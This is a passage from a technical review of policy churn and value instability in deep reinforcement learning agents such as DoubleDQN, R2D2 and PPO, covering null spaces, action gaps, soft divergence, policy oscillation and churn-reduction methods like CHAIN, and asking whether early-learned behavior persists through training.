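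The bandit differs from Atari churn in two ways. Every switch happens in the state that the learner is updating, not in one left out of the batch. Something other than the agent's preferences must also make the updates alternate between arms, because a purely greedy agent would stay with one arm, as in the lever example. A replay buffer that contains both arms would be enough.

The greedy action can keep changing even when values are calculated exactly. Suppose one path gives 1 point at the first step and 2 points at the third, while another gives 2 points at the second step and 2 at the fourth. Each sweep of policy evaluation takes one more step into account, so the first path looks better after one sweep, the second after two, the first after three and the second after four. Schaul and colleagues constructed a similar example with two chains of states. They think effects like this, which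 involve neither noise nor approximation, matter much less in their agents than noisy network training.

They also consider policy oscillation, a known problem in which the policy cycles because the approximator can't represent the right values. They think this explanation is unlikely because their networks should be able to represent the values well enough, and because deeper networks, which can represent more, churn more.

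### Global approximation and noise

From these results, Schaul and colleagues propose that churn mainly comes from two things together:

1. The function approximator is non-linear and global, like a deep network, so that each update can affect all states and actions.
2. Learning is noisy, because of small batches, large step sizes, noisy or moving targets, changing data, or data that contain some actions much more often than others.

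They think neither the network nor noise is enough by itself. The evidence for the role of the network is good, because it comes from both the frozen-layer experiments on Atari and the CATCH series. The evidence for noise is more indirect. Churn stayed high in the experiments with fixed data and fixed targets, but each removed only one possible source of instability. Other noise remained, so the results are compatible with the hypothesis but don't test it. A direct test would train the same deep network on exact targets with all states in every batch, and check whether churn disappears once the policy is optimal.

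The MNIST classifier is a deep network with reliable labels, and it churns little. But a classifier also learns to make one label much more probable than the others, so its low churn could come from low noise, large gaps between labels, or both. The Advantage Learning result suggests that small gaps between action values are a third cause of churn, alongside noise and global approximation, because a noisy global approximator won't change many greedy actions if the gaps are wide enough.

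Comparing batch sizes is another way to test the role of noise, since averaging over more records makes an update less noisy. R2D2's batches are 80 times as large as DoubleDQN's, which would cut the noise by a factor of about nine if all the records were independent. But R2D2's churn is only a third lower (6% against 9%). This is weak evidence against the hypothesis for at least two reasons. R2D2's records come in sequences of 80 consecutive steps, which resemble one another, so a batch contains much less independent information than its size suggests. And Adam and RMSProp divide each step by the recent size of the gradient, so when the gradient is mostly noise, reducing the noise barely shrinks the step.

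More recent work has used the relationship between churn and batch size without testing its cause. Park (2026), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling*, trained PQN, a value-based agent that learns without a replay buffer, and regularly measured the share of 2,048 recent states in which the greedy action had changed. On ten Atari games, this share started high and fell as training progressed. Park's method uses a small batch while the share is high and a larger one as it falls. Because the method sets the batch size according to churn, and the experiments compare scores, they don't show whether larger batches reduce churn. They do show that churn can fall a lot within a run, whereas DoubleDQN's churn showed no such general drop late in training.

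The evidence on network size is mixed. In CATCH, widening the hidden layers from 50 to 200 units increased churn in the DQN-like agent but decreased it in a simpler agent that learned without a replay buffer. Tang and Berseth found that policy churn increased when they made the networks of PPO, a policy-gradient method, up to 16 times wider or deeper. This increase may occur because the kernel adds up contributions from all the weights, so a larger network can change more at the same step size. Consistent with this explanation, dividing the step size by the square root of the scaling factor recovered some of the performance that PPO lost at larger scales.

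Normalization layers, which keep the signals inside a network within a stable range, could also affect churn by changing the kernel. In Clark and colleagues' Phoenix experiment, removing spectral normalization, which limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input, lowered churn from 3.8% to 3.3%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. They also tested layer normalization, which raised the agent's typical score on five Atari games from 7.7 to 8.2 times the human level, but they did not measure its effect on churn.

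It is also unclear how churn would change if a value network learned with a classification loss, which treats ranges of possible values as categories. Schaul and colleagues used a classification loss in CATCH, but to imitate the optimal policy directly. The network churned little after it had learned the task if that policy always made the same choice between equally good actions. Churn stayed high if the policy chose between them at random, because the network was learning exact ties. A value network with a classification loss would still have to learn nearly tied values, so its churn may not be as low as the imitating network's.

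## Which actions change, and whether the agent's behavior changes with them

In Pong, the greedy action keeps changing in about 5% of states per update after the agent's play is arguably optimal, yet the score stays flat. So many of these changes must make little difference to the game. Finding out which ones matter requires looking at the states where they occur and at what happens when the agent acts on them.

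### Different policies with the same value

Schaul and colleagues define the null space of a policy π as all the policies that have the same value as π in every state. They measure its size by its diameter, the largest policy change between any two of its members:

|Null(π)| = max W̄(π′, π″), where π′ and π″ are both in Null(π)

For greedy policies and equally weighted states, the diameter of a null space is the largest share of states in which two of its equally good policies can choose different actions. Null spaces are large when several buttons do the same thing, when several routes of equal length lead to the same place, or when actions often have no effect, such as when a character can't steer while falling.

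Suppose an agent moves one cell per step in a 5 × 5 grid with a reward in the top-left corner. The only direct move is left in the top row and up in the left column, but in the other 16 cells, moving up or left brings the agent one step closer. A policy that goes up whenever it can and one that goes left whenever it can therefore choose different actions in 16 of the 24 cells outside the goal, or 67%, but reach the corner in the same number of steps from every cell. The diameter of the null space is 0.67. An agent that alternated between these two policies at every update would churn more than seven times as fast as DoubleDQN and still always take a shortest path to the reward.

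If the reward moves to the top-right corner and the up-first agent learns to go there instead, it still goes up from every lower row. Its greedy action changes only in the top row, in at most 5 of the 25 cells. Changing the agent's destination here changes its policy far less than switching its route does.

Raw churn therefore can't show that an agent has given up a habit or a goal. The alternating agent drops and resumes the habit of going up first at every other update, but it always takes a shortest route to the same corner. (Whether it would still head for that corner if the reward were elsewhere is a question for tests outside training.)

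### Churn state by state in CATCH

Atari games are too large for anyone to compute their exact values and see which changes stay inside the null space. CATCH, the toy game with the falling ball, is small enough. The ball falls one row per step, and the paddle can move one column left, move one column right or stay. Early in the fall, most choices are reversible, but they become decisive as the ball gets closer. For a ball one column to the left of a paddle that is not next to a wall, the options are:

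| Rows between ball and paddle | Actions that still allow a catch | Gap between the best two actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | positive |
| 2 | left, stay | 0 |
| 3 or more | left, stay, right | 0 |

Schaul and colleagues trained their DQN-like agent on CATCH with 1,000 random seeds and recorded how often the greedy action changed in each state. They looked at four periods of training, two before and two after the agent's greedy policy reached the maximum score in 100 test episodes.

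After that point, the greedy action rarely changed in states where the exact action gap is positive, such as those where the ball is diagonally above the paddle. Most changes happened while the ball was higher up. As training continued, churn became more concentrated in states with a gap of zero, where the top actions are equally good, and the greedy action changed less and less often in states with a positive gap.

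Splitting the changes by action gap slightly overstates how many are harmless, because a gap of zero means only that the best two actions tie. In the middle row of the table, switching from left to stay is harmless but switching to right loses the ball, and both would count as changes in a state with no gap.

The greedy action also changed more often in states that the agent updated more often. Every episode started with the ball at the top and the paddle in the center, and the greedy action changed disproportionately often in these starting states. When the paddle started in a random position, this large difference disappeared. Part of the contrast between high and low balls may therefore come from how often the agent saw each state.

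When the paddle is against a wall with the ball just above it, staying still and pushing into the wall have the same effect. Churn in these states was relatively low early in training and shortly after convergence, but higher much later. The researchers attribute this to the agent first having to learn that the two actions are worth the same. Some churn therefore appears because the agent's estimates have become more accurate.

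### Why the switches on Atari look unstructured

Schaul and colleagues conclude that Atari agents do not switch mostly between equivalent actions, although one might expect them to if churn stays mostly inside the null space. They counted which actions replaced which and found no such pattern, either in Pong or when R2D2 had three copies of every action. Random switching among those 54 actions would land on a copy of the same action only about 4% of the time, so switches confined to copies would have stood out.

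This makes sense if the agent never learns that the copies are equivalent. *Characterizing the Action-Generalization Gap in Deep Q-Learning* (2022) compared DQN with an idealized version that was told which actions are similar. In most of the six Atari games tested, DQN fell well behind when it had duplicate actions or all 18 joystick actions. A copy that DQN has tried less often, or with different random outcomes, gets a different value estimate.

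A second reason would apply even to an agent with accurate estimates. The counts add up switches from all states, so they can reveal only pairs of actions that are equivalent nearly everywhere, but many actions are equivalent only in some states. Suppose a CATCH agent churned only while the ball was so high that all three actions were still safe. Left, stay and right would replace one another about equally often, so the counts would look random even though no switch ever caused a miss.

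In many states of Atari games, the choice of action makes little difference. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the driving game Enduro, where steering left or right matters only when a collision is imminent. The paper's network estimates the value of the state separately from the relative merits of the actions. The part that compares actions responded strongly to the screen when a car was directly ahead, and hardly at all when the road was clear.

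The method in *No Prior Mask* (2023) learns which actions have similar effects in a given state. In the shooting game Demon Attack, when the player has no bullets and can only move sideways, it groups the joystick actions into three clusters for moving left, moving right and doing nothing. In that state, moving left while firing has the same effect as moving left, but the effects differ once the player can shoot again.

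Nelson (2021), in *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games*, measured how much the choice of input matters in 103 games. Nelson estimated each game's branching factor, the average number of new states a player can reach from a given state, by counting the first million distinct states reachable from the start. The median was 1.19, although the games offer between 3 and 18 actions per frame. Pong has 6 actions and a branching factor of 1.06. At that rate, the number of newly reachable states grows only about 33-fold in a second of play (60 frames), despite the 6⁶⁰ possible input sequences.

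Nelson gives two reasons for such low numbers. First, games often ignore input. Q*bert does so while the character is mid-jump, and Space Invaders ignores the fire button while the player's previous shot is in the air. Second, different sequences of inputs can lead to the same state. In Breakout, the player can move the paddle in many ways while the ball is away and still meet it at the same spot.

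These figures probably understate how much an agent's choices matter. They describe single frames near the start of a game, while Atari agents usually hold each action for four frames and reach later stages. An average also hides the few moments when a choice is decisive. Still, the figures show that a large share of switches on Atari could be harmless, and that counts of which action replaced which would not reveal this.

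Some indirect evidence suggests that many switches are harmless. R2D2 computes its targets from five recorded steps of play at a time. If its current policy would have acted differently at one of the later steps, the recorded rewards no longer reflect what that policy would earn, and methods that correct for this cut the sequence there. Copies of R2D2 that are 100 updates apart disagree in 20% to 60% of states, so if disagreements were independent, only 3% to 41% of five-step sequences would survive uncut. But agents that skip this correction often learn surprisingly well. Schaul and colleagues suggest, as an intuition they did not measure, that the old and new policies may lie approximately in each other's null space, so that the recorded actions are about as good as the ones the agent would now choose. Uncorrected sequences could also work because passing rewards back faster helps more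 than using outdated actions hurts.

### What a switch costs

Exact ties are rare outside toy problems, so what matters in practice is how much an agent loses by switching between nearly equal actions. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) uses a simple bound. If each estimate changes by at most Λ, the greedy action can change only where the action gap is at most 2Λ, because at most the best action's estimate falls by Λ and the second-best action's rises by Λ. By the same reasoning, if the old estimates were correct, the new greedy action is worth at most 2Λ less than the old one. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) likewise observes that small gaps make wrong choices more likely but less harmful.

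The gaps between action values in Atari games can be very small. In Seaquest, Wang and colleagues found an average gap of about 0.04 in states with an average value of about 15. Two actions that far apart can switch order if their estimates are off by about 0.02 in opposite directions, which is just over a tenth of a percent of the value.

A small mistake can still lose a lot of reward if the agent repeats it. Suppose the 5 × 5 grid pays 1 point on reaching the top-left corner, and γ = 0.99. In the cell just to the right of the corner, going left is worth 1. Going right, coming straight back and then going left is worth 0.99² ≈ 0.98, only 0.02 less. But if the greedy action in this cell switches to right and stays there, the agent goes back and forth forever. For the up-first agent, this switch in one cell, 4% of the grid, makes the goal unreachable from 20 of the 24 non-goal cells.

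The error usually doesn't last long in a learning agent, because each round trip lowers its estimate for going right. But a policy can still fail completely when its choice in every state is close to optimal. The worst-case loss over a whole episode is 2Λ / (1 − γ), which is 100 times the loss from one choice when γ = 0.99. An agent that makes a new mistake in each state it visits can lose as much as one that repeats the same mistake.

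Tang and Berseth provide evidence that some of the change on real tasks is harmful. Their penalty on value churn clearly raised DoubleDQN's scores in MinAtar, especially in Asterix and Seaquest. But the penalty also affects how the network learns, so the gain may come from better value estimates as well as from fewer harmful switches between actions.

### Measurements that separate the two kinds of change

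The most direct measurement is churn restricted to states where the choice of action matters. Schaul and colleagues measured this on CATCH, where they had the exact values. For larger problems, *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) describes a way to find such states without exact values. The agent takes a random action in a state, continues with its usual policy, and observes the return. The method labels as critical the 10% of states where knowing the action most reduces the variance of the return.

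*CARL* (2025) made a similar measurement on language models that search the web to answer questions. It resampled the model's action at different points of a search and checked whether the outcome changed. In over half of the states, resampling made almost no difference. In about 10%, the standard deviation of the reward was above 0.4, which for a reward of 0 or 1 means a chance of success between 20% and 80%. The model's choices were also more random in these critical states. Although *CARL* did not measure churn, its results are a reason not to assume that every agent is most settled where it matters most, as the converged CATCH agent was. Combining such a test with the churn measurement on Atari would show what share of the 9% falls in critical states, but nobody seems to have done so.

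Another approach is to compare the consequences of a disagreement between policies. *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* (2022) counts two policies as different in a state only if they are likely to take different actions and end up in different next states. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) runs both policies for a fixed number of steps from each state where they disagree, then compares the states they end up in.

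The result can depend heavily on the number of steps. If the up-first and left-first agents start in the bottom-right corner of the grid, they are in opposite corners after four steps and in the same corner after eight. *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (2020) compares agents by the states they visit, which would mark these two as very different because their routes share only the start and the goal. That is correct if the question is whether the agent's data is locked in, but wrong if the question is whether its goal is, because both agents reach the same goal. Schaul and colleagues did not compare successive Atari policies in this way.

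The third quantity is the return after a single update. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* for simulated robots that learn to walk or run. These agents output continuous joint commands, so they have no greedy action that could switch, but every update still shifts their behavior. They took 600 policies from training runs of three algorithms. From each one, they made 1,000 separate updates with different random batches and ran each updated policy for 1,000 steps. The environment and the policies were deterministic, so any difference in return came from the update.

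Many policies were fragile, and for some of them up to roughly 10% of updates cut the return to less than half of its most common value. The researchers compared successful and failing policies that were each one update from the same starting point. In nearly all pairs, both policies at first collected reward at the same rate and moved with a similar gait, until the failing one suddenly misstepped and fell over or got stuck. Most of the behavior survived the update, and the failures came from a small change at a critical moment. These moments resemble the decisive states in CATCH, except that here updates kept disturbing the agent's behavior in them. *Moments Matter* (2026) also measures instability by the distribution of returns after an update.

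An update could also change an agent's behavior while leaving its average return almost unchanged. For example, Rahn and colleagues show two policies for a one-legged hopping robot that have similar returns but different gaits. One gait is upright and stable, while the other is curved, sometimes faster, and more likely to fail.

To find out whether early behavior persists, researchers have to compare versions of the policy from distant points in training. Rahn and colleagues averaged the weights of two policies in 100 different proportions and checked whether any blend's return fell below a tenth of the lower of the two original returns. This happened often when the policies came from different runs but almost never when they came from the same run, even if hundreds of thousands of updates separated them. The researchers conjecture that each run specializes in one family of behaviors.

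If that is right, something about a run persists while individual updates keep disturbing its behavior. But the experiment doesn't establish this. Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, and a blend of their weights can then perform badly, so blends from different runs could fail even if the runs had learned identical behavior. A blend can also score well when the two original networks act differently. The earliest copies come from 5% of the way into a run, so the experiment misses the agent's first behavior.

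Schaul and colleagues made a different long-range comparison in their experiment with a frozen DoubleDQN agent, also tracking how far the learning copy drifted from the original. Agents that learn only from another agent's play can become unstable and even collapse because they never get to test their own mistakes, so the drift doesn't show how much of its behavior an ordinary agent would keep. To settle the question for actions on Atari, a study would have to compare early and late copies of the same agent in critical states, with copies from nearby updates and from other runs as baselines. No published study appears to have done this.

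### Testing the premise

The argument from churn depends on the premise that if the greedy action changed, the behavior was not fixed. This is true if "behavior" means the button the agent would press in a given state right now. But few of these changes affect play immediately. DoubleDQN takes only four actions between updates, so at most four of the roughly 90,000 changes that an update makes across the replay buffer can affect play before the next update.

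If behavior means the route an agent takes, the result it gets or the goal it pursues, the premise holds only if the new action leads somewhere different. This is false for every change on the grid that swaps one shortest route for another, and for most changes in CATCH after the agent has converged. For the simulated robots, it is usually false for a single update, but occasionally an update has drastic results. On Atari, the share of changes that lead somewhere different is unknown.

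Churn would be irrelevant to the lock-in of actions only if a very small share of the changes happened where the choice of action matters. Even if that share were 1% for DoubleDQN, a full run would still include about 10,000 consequential changes per state, averaged over all states. These changes would be evidence against the claim that a learned action is never dislodged, even briefly, but they could all be consistent with the weaker claim that the agent keeps returning to the action it learned early, since a switch and its reversal each count as a change.

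## How errors in learned values grow, cycle and sometimes recover

In some Atari training runs, an agent's value estimates rise above a million in games where no true value can exceed 100, then later return to plausible numbers. Such large swings seem even harder to reconcile with early lock-in than changes in the greedy action. How strongly they count as evidence against lock-in depends on what makes the estimates rise and fall, and on how much of the agent's earlier learning remains afterwards.

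### Two states and one weight

An agent's value estimates can grow without limit if it combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning. Sutton and Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, call this combination the deadly triad. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published a small example of the problem in 1997. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses that example to introduce a large experiment on Atari games.

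The example has two states and no choice of action. State 1 leads to state 2, which leads back to itself. (In the usual version the episode eventually ends, which changes little here.) All rewards are 0, so both states are worth 0. The agent has a single weight, w, and estimates the value of state 1 as w and state 2 as 2w, so its estimates are correct only if w is 0.

Suppose that training updates only state 1. The target is γ · 2w, the error is 2γw − w, and a step of size α changes the weight by

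Δw = α · (2γ − 1) · w

If γ is above ½, every update moves w further from 0. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, w grows by 8% per update, or about 2,200-fold in 100 updates.

| Updates | Estimate for state 1 (w) | Estimate for state 2 (2w) | Target for state 1 (1.8w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 2.16 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 2.16 | 4.32 | 3.89 |
| 100 | 2,200 | 4,400 | 3,960 |

The estimate never catches up with the target because both depend on w. The first update raises the estimate for state 1 by 0.08, but it also raises the estimate for state 2 by 0.16, which raises the target by 0.144. The change in state 2 is value churn because the update didn't train on that state, and it is twice as large as the intended correction.

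Removing any one part of the triad stops the growth. With a table in place of the weight, the estimate for state 2 would stay at 2, and the estimate for state 1 would rise to 1.8 and stop there. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the reward that actually followed, which is 0, so w would shrink by 10% per update. With on-policy learning, the agent would update each state as often as it visits it, so it would update state 2 many times for every update of state 1. Each update of state 2 moves its estimate of 2w toward a target of 1.8w, which shrinks w by 4%, so two of them are enough to cancel one update of state 1. If the agent updated both states equally often, w would still grow by about 3.7% per pair of updates.

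A target network slows the growth but doesn't stop it. If the training program refreshes the target network every 100 updates, w moves to 1.8 times the frozen weight and stays there until the next refresh. It grows 1.8-fold in 100 updates, instead of 2,200-fold without a target network.

Van Hasselt and colleagues also show that a small change to the approximator can make the estimates recover. They add a second trainable number, u, so that the estimates become w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), and train both states equally often. The estimates seem to diverge at first but then settle at the correct value of 0.

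The estimates recover because their growth changes u. Each update changes u by an amount proportional to w², so u barely moves while w is small and moves quickly once w is large. As u rises, the two estimates become more alike. The estimate for state 2 is twice the estimate for state 1 at u = 0, but only 1.25 times as large at u = 3. The target for state 1 then exceeds its estimate by 12.5% instead of 80%, and the downward corrections at state 2 outweigh the upward ones at state 1. With γ = 0.9, small steps, and initial values of w = 1 and u = 0, the estimate for state 2 rises from 2 to nearly 11 and then falls to 0, while u ends up at about 2.9.

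### Soft divergence on 57 Atari games

To find out which of these patterns deep networks follow, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN with 336 combinations of settings on each of 57 Atari games. The combinations covered four ways of computing the target, three values for the number of recorded steps before bootstrapping, seven ways of choosing records from the replay buffer, and four network sizes. They ran each combination three times per game, for a total of 57,456 runs. Each run lasted about 20 million frames, a tenth as long as a full DoubleDQN run in Schaul and colleagues' experiments.

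The researchers clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1 and used a discount factor of 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. They called any estimate beyond that limit soft divergence. None of the runs diverged without limit, unlike the example with a single weight. But estimates in many runs passed 100, and they frequently rose above a million before typically falling back below 100, as in the version of the example with the added parameter.

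How often this happened depended strongly on which network picked the next action for the target and which one scored it:

| Method | Picks the next action | Scores it | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | current network | current network | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | target network | current network | 33% |
| Target Q-learning | target network | target network | below 33% |
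| Double Q-learning | current network | target network | about 10% |

These variants separate two problems with plain Q-learning. First, the action with the highest estimate is often one whose estimate is too high, so taking the maximum builds a systematic overestimate into the target. Scoring the action with a different network reduces this bias because that network is less likely to make the same errors. Second, plain Q-learning bootstraps from the network it is updating, so an update can raise its own target. Inverse double Q-learning addresses only the first problem. A frozen scoring network prevents the second until the next refresh. The results suggest that both problems contribute to soft divergence.

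Bootstrapping from a later state also made soft divergence less common. Plain Q-learning diverged softly in 94% of runs when it bootstrapped after one step and in 21% when it bootstrapped after ten. In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, the ten-step target for state 1 is 0.9¹⁰ · 2w ≈ 0.70w. This is below the current estimate, w, so w shrinks instead of growing.

Prioritized replay, which draws records with large errors more often, had the opposite effect. It moves the training data further from what the current policy would generate. Stronger prioritization raised the rate of soft divergence from 52% to 77% for plain Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning. The rate was up to 10% higher when the researchers left out the usual correction, which gives less weight to records drawn too often.

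They had expected larger networks to diverge less, because a network with more capacity can learn values for different states more independently, as a table does. But with plain Q-learning, 67% of runs with larger networks diverged softly, compared with 53% with small ones. With double Q-learning, the rate stayed at about 10% regardless of size. The larger networks still scored better, despite the added instability under plain Q-learning.

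Across all settings, runs with unrealistic values tended to score poorly. Part of this correlation may come from the settings themselves, because bootstrapping after ten steps both prevents soft divergence and spreads rewards faster. Some plain Q-learning runs played reasonably well with value estimates of around 1,000, which suggests that they still ranked the actions roughly correctly. An agent that overestimates every action's value tenfold still has the same greedy policy. The best setting overall used the plain Q-learning target with ten-step bootstrapping, uniform replay and a large network.

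A huge estimate is therefore weak evidence that the agent's behavior has changed. Plausible estimates do not show that it has stayed the same either, because tiny errors can change the greedy action where the action gap is small. The measure also records only the highest absolute estimate, so a bad estimate in one state can make a run count as softly divergent. An estimate below 100 can still be far too high, since the values an agent can realistically reach in these games are usually much lower.

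### Cycling between a few policies

Value estimates can also stay within bounds without ever settling. Researchers have known since the 1990s that approximate methods can keep cycling through the same policies, which they call policy oscillation. Wagner's *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration* describes probably the simplest case. An agent chooses left or right twice in a row, but the two situations look the same to it, so it has only one estimate for each action. It earns a reward of 1 only if it goes left and then right.

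Suppose that going right the first time ends the episode, that the agent takes its non-greedy action 5% of the time, and that it evaluates each policy by averaging actual returns. Its estimates are then:

| Current greedy action | Estimate for left | Estimate for right | Next greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.03 | 0.49 | Right |
| Right | 0.90 | 0.05 | Left |

While the agent goes left, it usually reaches the second decision, where going right occasionally earns the reward, so right looks better. Once right is the greedy action, the agent usually ends the episode immediately. But when it goes left by chance, it then goes right and gets the reward, so left looks better again. The agent switches back and forth forever and earns the reward in just under 5% of episodes. Choosing at random would earn it in 25%.

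Wagner explains oscillation as overshooting. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly, can gradually raise the probability of going right and stop near one half, where the mixed policy is good. Switching to the greedy action is like taking a gradient step of infinite length, so it jumps past that policy every time. Wagner adds that bootstrapping can also cause oscillation when the agent treats identical-looking states as a single state and then predicts a reward it can't reach.

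A common description of such cycles divides the space of possible weights into regions within which all weights have the same greedy policy. Learning within a region pulls the weights towards weights that approximate the values of that region's policy. If those lie in another region, the weights cross a boundary, the policy changes, and the pull changes direction. According to *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), nothing guarantees that the policies in such a cycle are good. The paper also describes *chattering*, in which the weights converge while the policy keeps changing. This can happen if the weights settle on a boundary, where even tiny steps change the greedy action.

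Gordon's *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* proves that the weights in SARSA(0) eventually enter a bounded region and stay there, though they may keep moving inside it forever. SARSA(0) resembles Q-learning, but its target uses the next action the agent actually takes instead of the one it estimates to be best. The proof covers a version with a linear approximator and a policy that changes only between episodes. While the policy is fixed, updates on average pull the weights towards one point. Because the number of possible policies is finite, all these points lie within a bounded region, which keeps the weights bounded too. Gordon warns that the region may be too large to give a useful limit on the error in the estimates, but also notes that in practice often only a few policies are ever greedy after an initial period of exploration.

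In the left-right example, the agent switches policy after every evaluation, so its actions aren't locked in. But it only ever alternates between two policies, so its behavior doesn't change freely either. Copies saved an even number of switches apart agree perfectly. A test that compares an early copy with one late copy could therefore find complete persistence or complete change, depending on when the researchers saved the late one.

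Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, analyzed Q-learning and SARSA with linear approximators and ε-greedy exploration. They found that these methods can oscillate and chatter, but can also converge to different policies in different runs, possibly even to the worst one. The policy a run converges to then depends on its path, which is closer to what proponents of early lock-in predict. Because the analysis covers linear approximators, it shows that such dependence is possible in value-based learning, but not how common it is in deep networks.

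Schaul and colleagues think policy oscillation is unlikely to explain churn, because their networks should have enough capacity to represent the values. The two are similar in that the policy never settles. But they think it is more useful to picture each update as pushing the value function across boundaries between neighboring regions, often without any effect on performance.

The argument from capacity has a possible gap. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) points out that alternating between evaluating a policy and switching to the greedy one can go wrong even if the approximator can represent the optimal policy and evaluate it without error. This can happen because learning also passes through other policies whose values the approximator may distort. Schaul and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the network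 can represent every policy's values, but they don't test it directly.

Their experiment with fixed data and Monte Carlo targets is better evidence, because churn stayed high even though the network had no loop of evaluation and improvement in which to oscillate. Oscillation may still add slower policy changes over a run, which a measurement of single updates would miss.

### The chain effect and CHAIN

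In the two-state example, churn in state 2 raises the target for state 1, which makes the next update larger. Tang and Berseth argue that something similar happens throughout deep reinforcement learning, and call it the chain effect. They consider agents that alternate between updating a value network and a policy network.

An update to the value network can also change its estimates for states outside the batch. The policy network learns to choose actions with high estimated values, so these changes alter its next update. That update also changes actions in states outside its own batch, which changes the targets from which the value network learns. Each network's churn biases the other's next update, and these biases can accumulate and amplify each other. Agents like DQN have only a value network, and their greedy policy picks the action with the highest estimated value, so value churn can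 change the policy immediately.

Tang and Berseth derive the bias in each update from the formulas for churn, but whether the biases grow over thousands of updates is harder to derive. Their evidence for this is indirect: reducing churn usually improves learning. Their method, CHAIN, includes the penalty that reduced DoubleDQN's churn in MinAtar. For a value network, the program minimizes

loss on the training batch + λ · average of (Q_t(s̄, ā) − Q_{t−1}(s̄, ā))²

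where Q_t is the current network, Q_{t−1} is the network one update earlier, and the average runs over a second, separately drawn batch. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a policy network, the penalty is the distance between the current and previous policies' action probabilities on the second batch.

Ideally, the penalty would limit the change made by the next update, but the new weights aren't available yet. Instead, it pulls the network's outputs back towards their values before the last update, except where the training batch pushes them elsewhere. In one version, the program adjusts λ during training to keep the penalty at a fixed fraction of the main loss, between 2% and 10% depending on the tasks.

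The clearest results are for PPO, a method that limits how much each update may change the policy. It computes the ratio of each recorded action's new probability to its old one, and stops rewarding changes that push this ratio outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. But this limit applies only to states in the current batch. If one batch raises the ratio for a state to 1.15 and churn from the next batch multiplies it by 1.1, the ratio becomes about 1.27, and the second update does nothing to correct it.

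Because larger networks made PPO churn more and perform worse, Tang and Berseth also trained enlarged PPO agents on simulated robots for 10 million steps, with and without the penalty. These are the average returns over six seeds:

| PPO networks | Ant, without → with CHAIN | Humanoid, without → with CHAIN | Walker2d, without → with CHAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times wider | 3,014 → 4,917 | 2,998 → 4,831 | 3,795 → 4,668 |
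| 4 times deeper | 2,778 → 3,760 | 3,489 → 4,091 | 2,846 → 3,243 |

On Humanoid, PPO reached 1,620 at the original network size. With networks eight times wider, CHAIN raised the return from 3,198 to 5,246. These gains are all several times larger than the standard errors, except for the deeper networks on Walker2d, where the two results differ by about 400 and each has a standard error of 170 to 260. Returns still grew less than proportionally with network size, and the researchers don't claim to have solved the scaling problem.

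Penalizing policy churn often helped TD3 and SAC, two off-policy actor-critic methods, but penalizing value churn helped only slightly. Tang and Berseth suggest that these methods' target networks already reduce value churn. The penalty also usually helped in offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset. It raised the average score of AWAC, another actor-critic method, from 81 to about 100 on a task in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen.

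IQL, another offline method, trains its value networks only on recorded actions, so its policy can't influence its values and the full chain effect can't occur. Penalizing policy churn still improved its average score on five of six maze tasks, though several of these differences were small relative to the uncertainty. Less churn can therefore help an agent even without the full chain effect, so the gains on other tasks don't show by themselves how much that effect matters.

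CHAIN's penalty keeps an agent closer to its previous outputs, and agents trained with it usually learn better. So at least some churn overwrites things worth keeping, rather than helping the agent escape old habits. But the penalty only compares versions one update apart, which leaves open whether a CHAIN agent's final behavior resembles its early behavior more than an ordinary agent's does.

### Stable Q-learning since 2025

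Most recent work on the stability of Q-learning concerns target networks, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the main way to keep methods like DQN stable. Theory has lagged behind their use. According to *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026), earlier proofs that target networks stabilize learning mostly dealt with estimating the value of a policy instead of finding the best one, or relied on extra assumptions about the approximator. One of these proofs shows that a target network combined with an over-parameterized linear approximator, which has more weights than it needs, can make off-policy bootstrapping stable.

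*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also reports a 2023 result for deep networks. Under certain conditions, the error in DQN's Q-value estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the size of the replay buffer. One condition is that the network can represent the true Q-values exactly. If the conditions hold, early errors in the values eventually stop mattering, which would be strong evidence against the lock-in of actions wherever one action is clearly best. But the conditions are demanding, and an Atari agent whose early behavior keeps some states out of its buffer may not meet them.

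Refreshing a target network less often makes learning more stable, but the agent then learns from older estimates. Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026), in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, try to reduce this problem by giving more weight to records for which the current and target networks largely agree. They report a median gain of 38% in peak score on Atari-10, a selection of ten games, for less than 4% more computing time. Peak score is the best score an agent reaches at any point, so it doesn't show whether the agent keeps that skill. *Deep Q-Learning with Gradient Target Tracking* (2025) replaces the periodic copying with gradient steps that move the target network gradually towards the current one.

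A target network is not essential if something else limits how far an update can raise its own target. PQN, the agent in Park's experiments, doesn't use one and relies partly on normalization layers for stability. The plain Q-learning variants in van Hasselt and colleagues' experiment didn't use one either, and one of them was the best setting of all, although most of the others diverged softly.

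This makes the extreme swings reported in 2018 a property of particular designs more than of value-based learning in general. Better-stabilized agents might also hold on to their early behavior more firmly, but stable values alone don't imply this. DoubleDQN churns heavily, even though its way of computing targets was among the most stable in the 2018 comparison.

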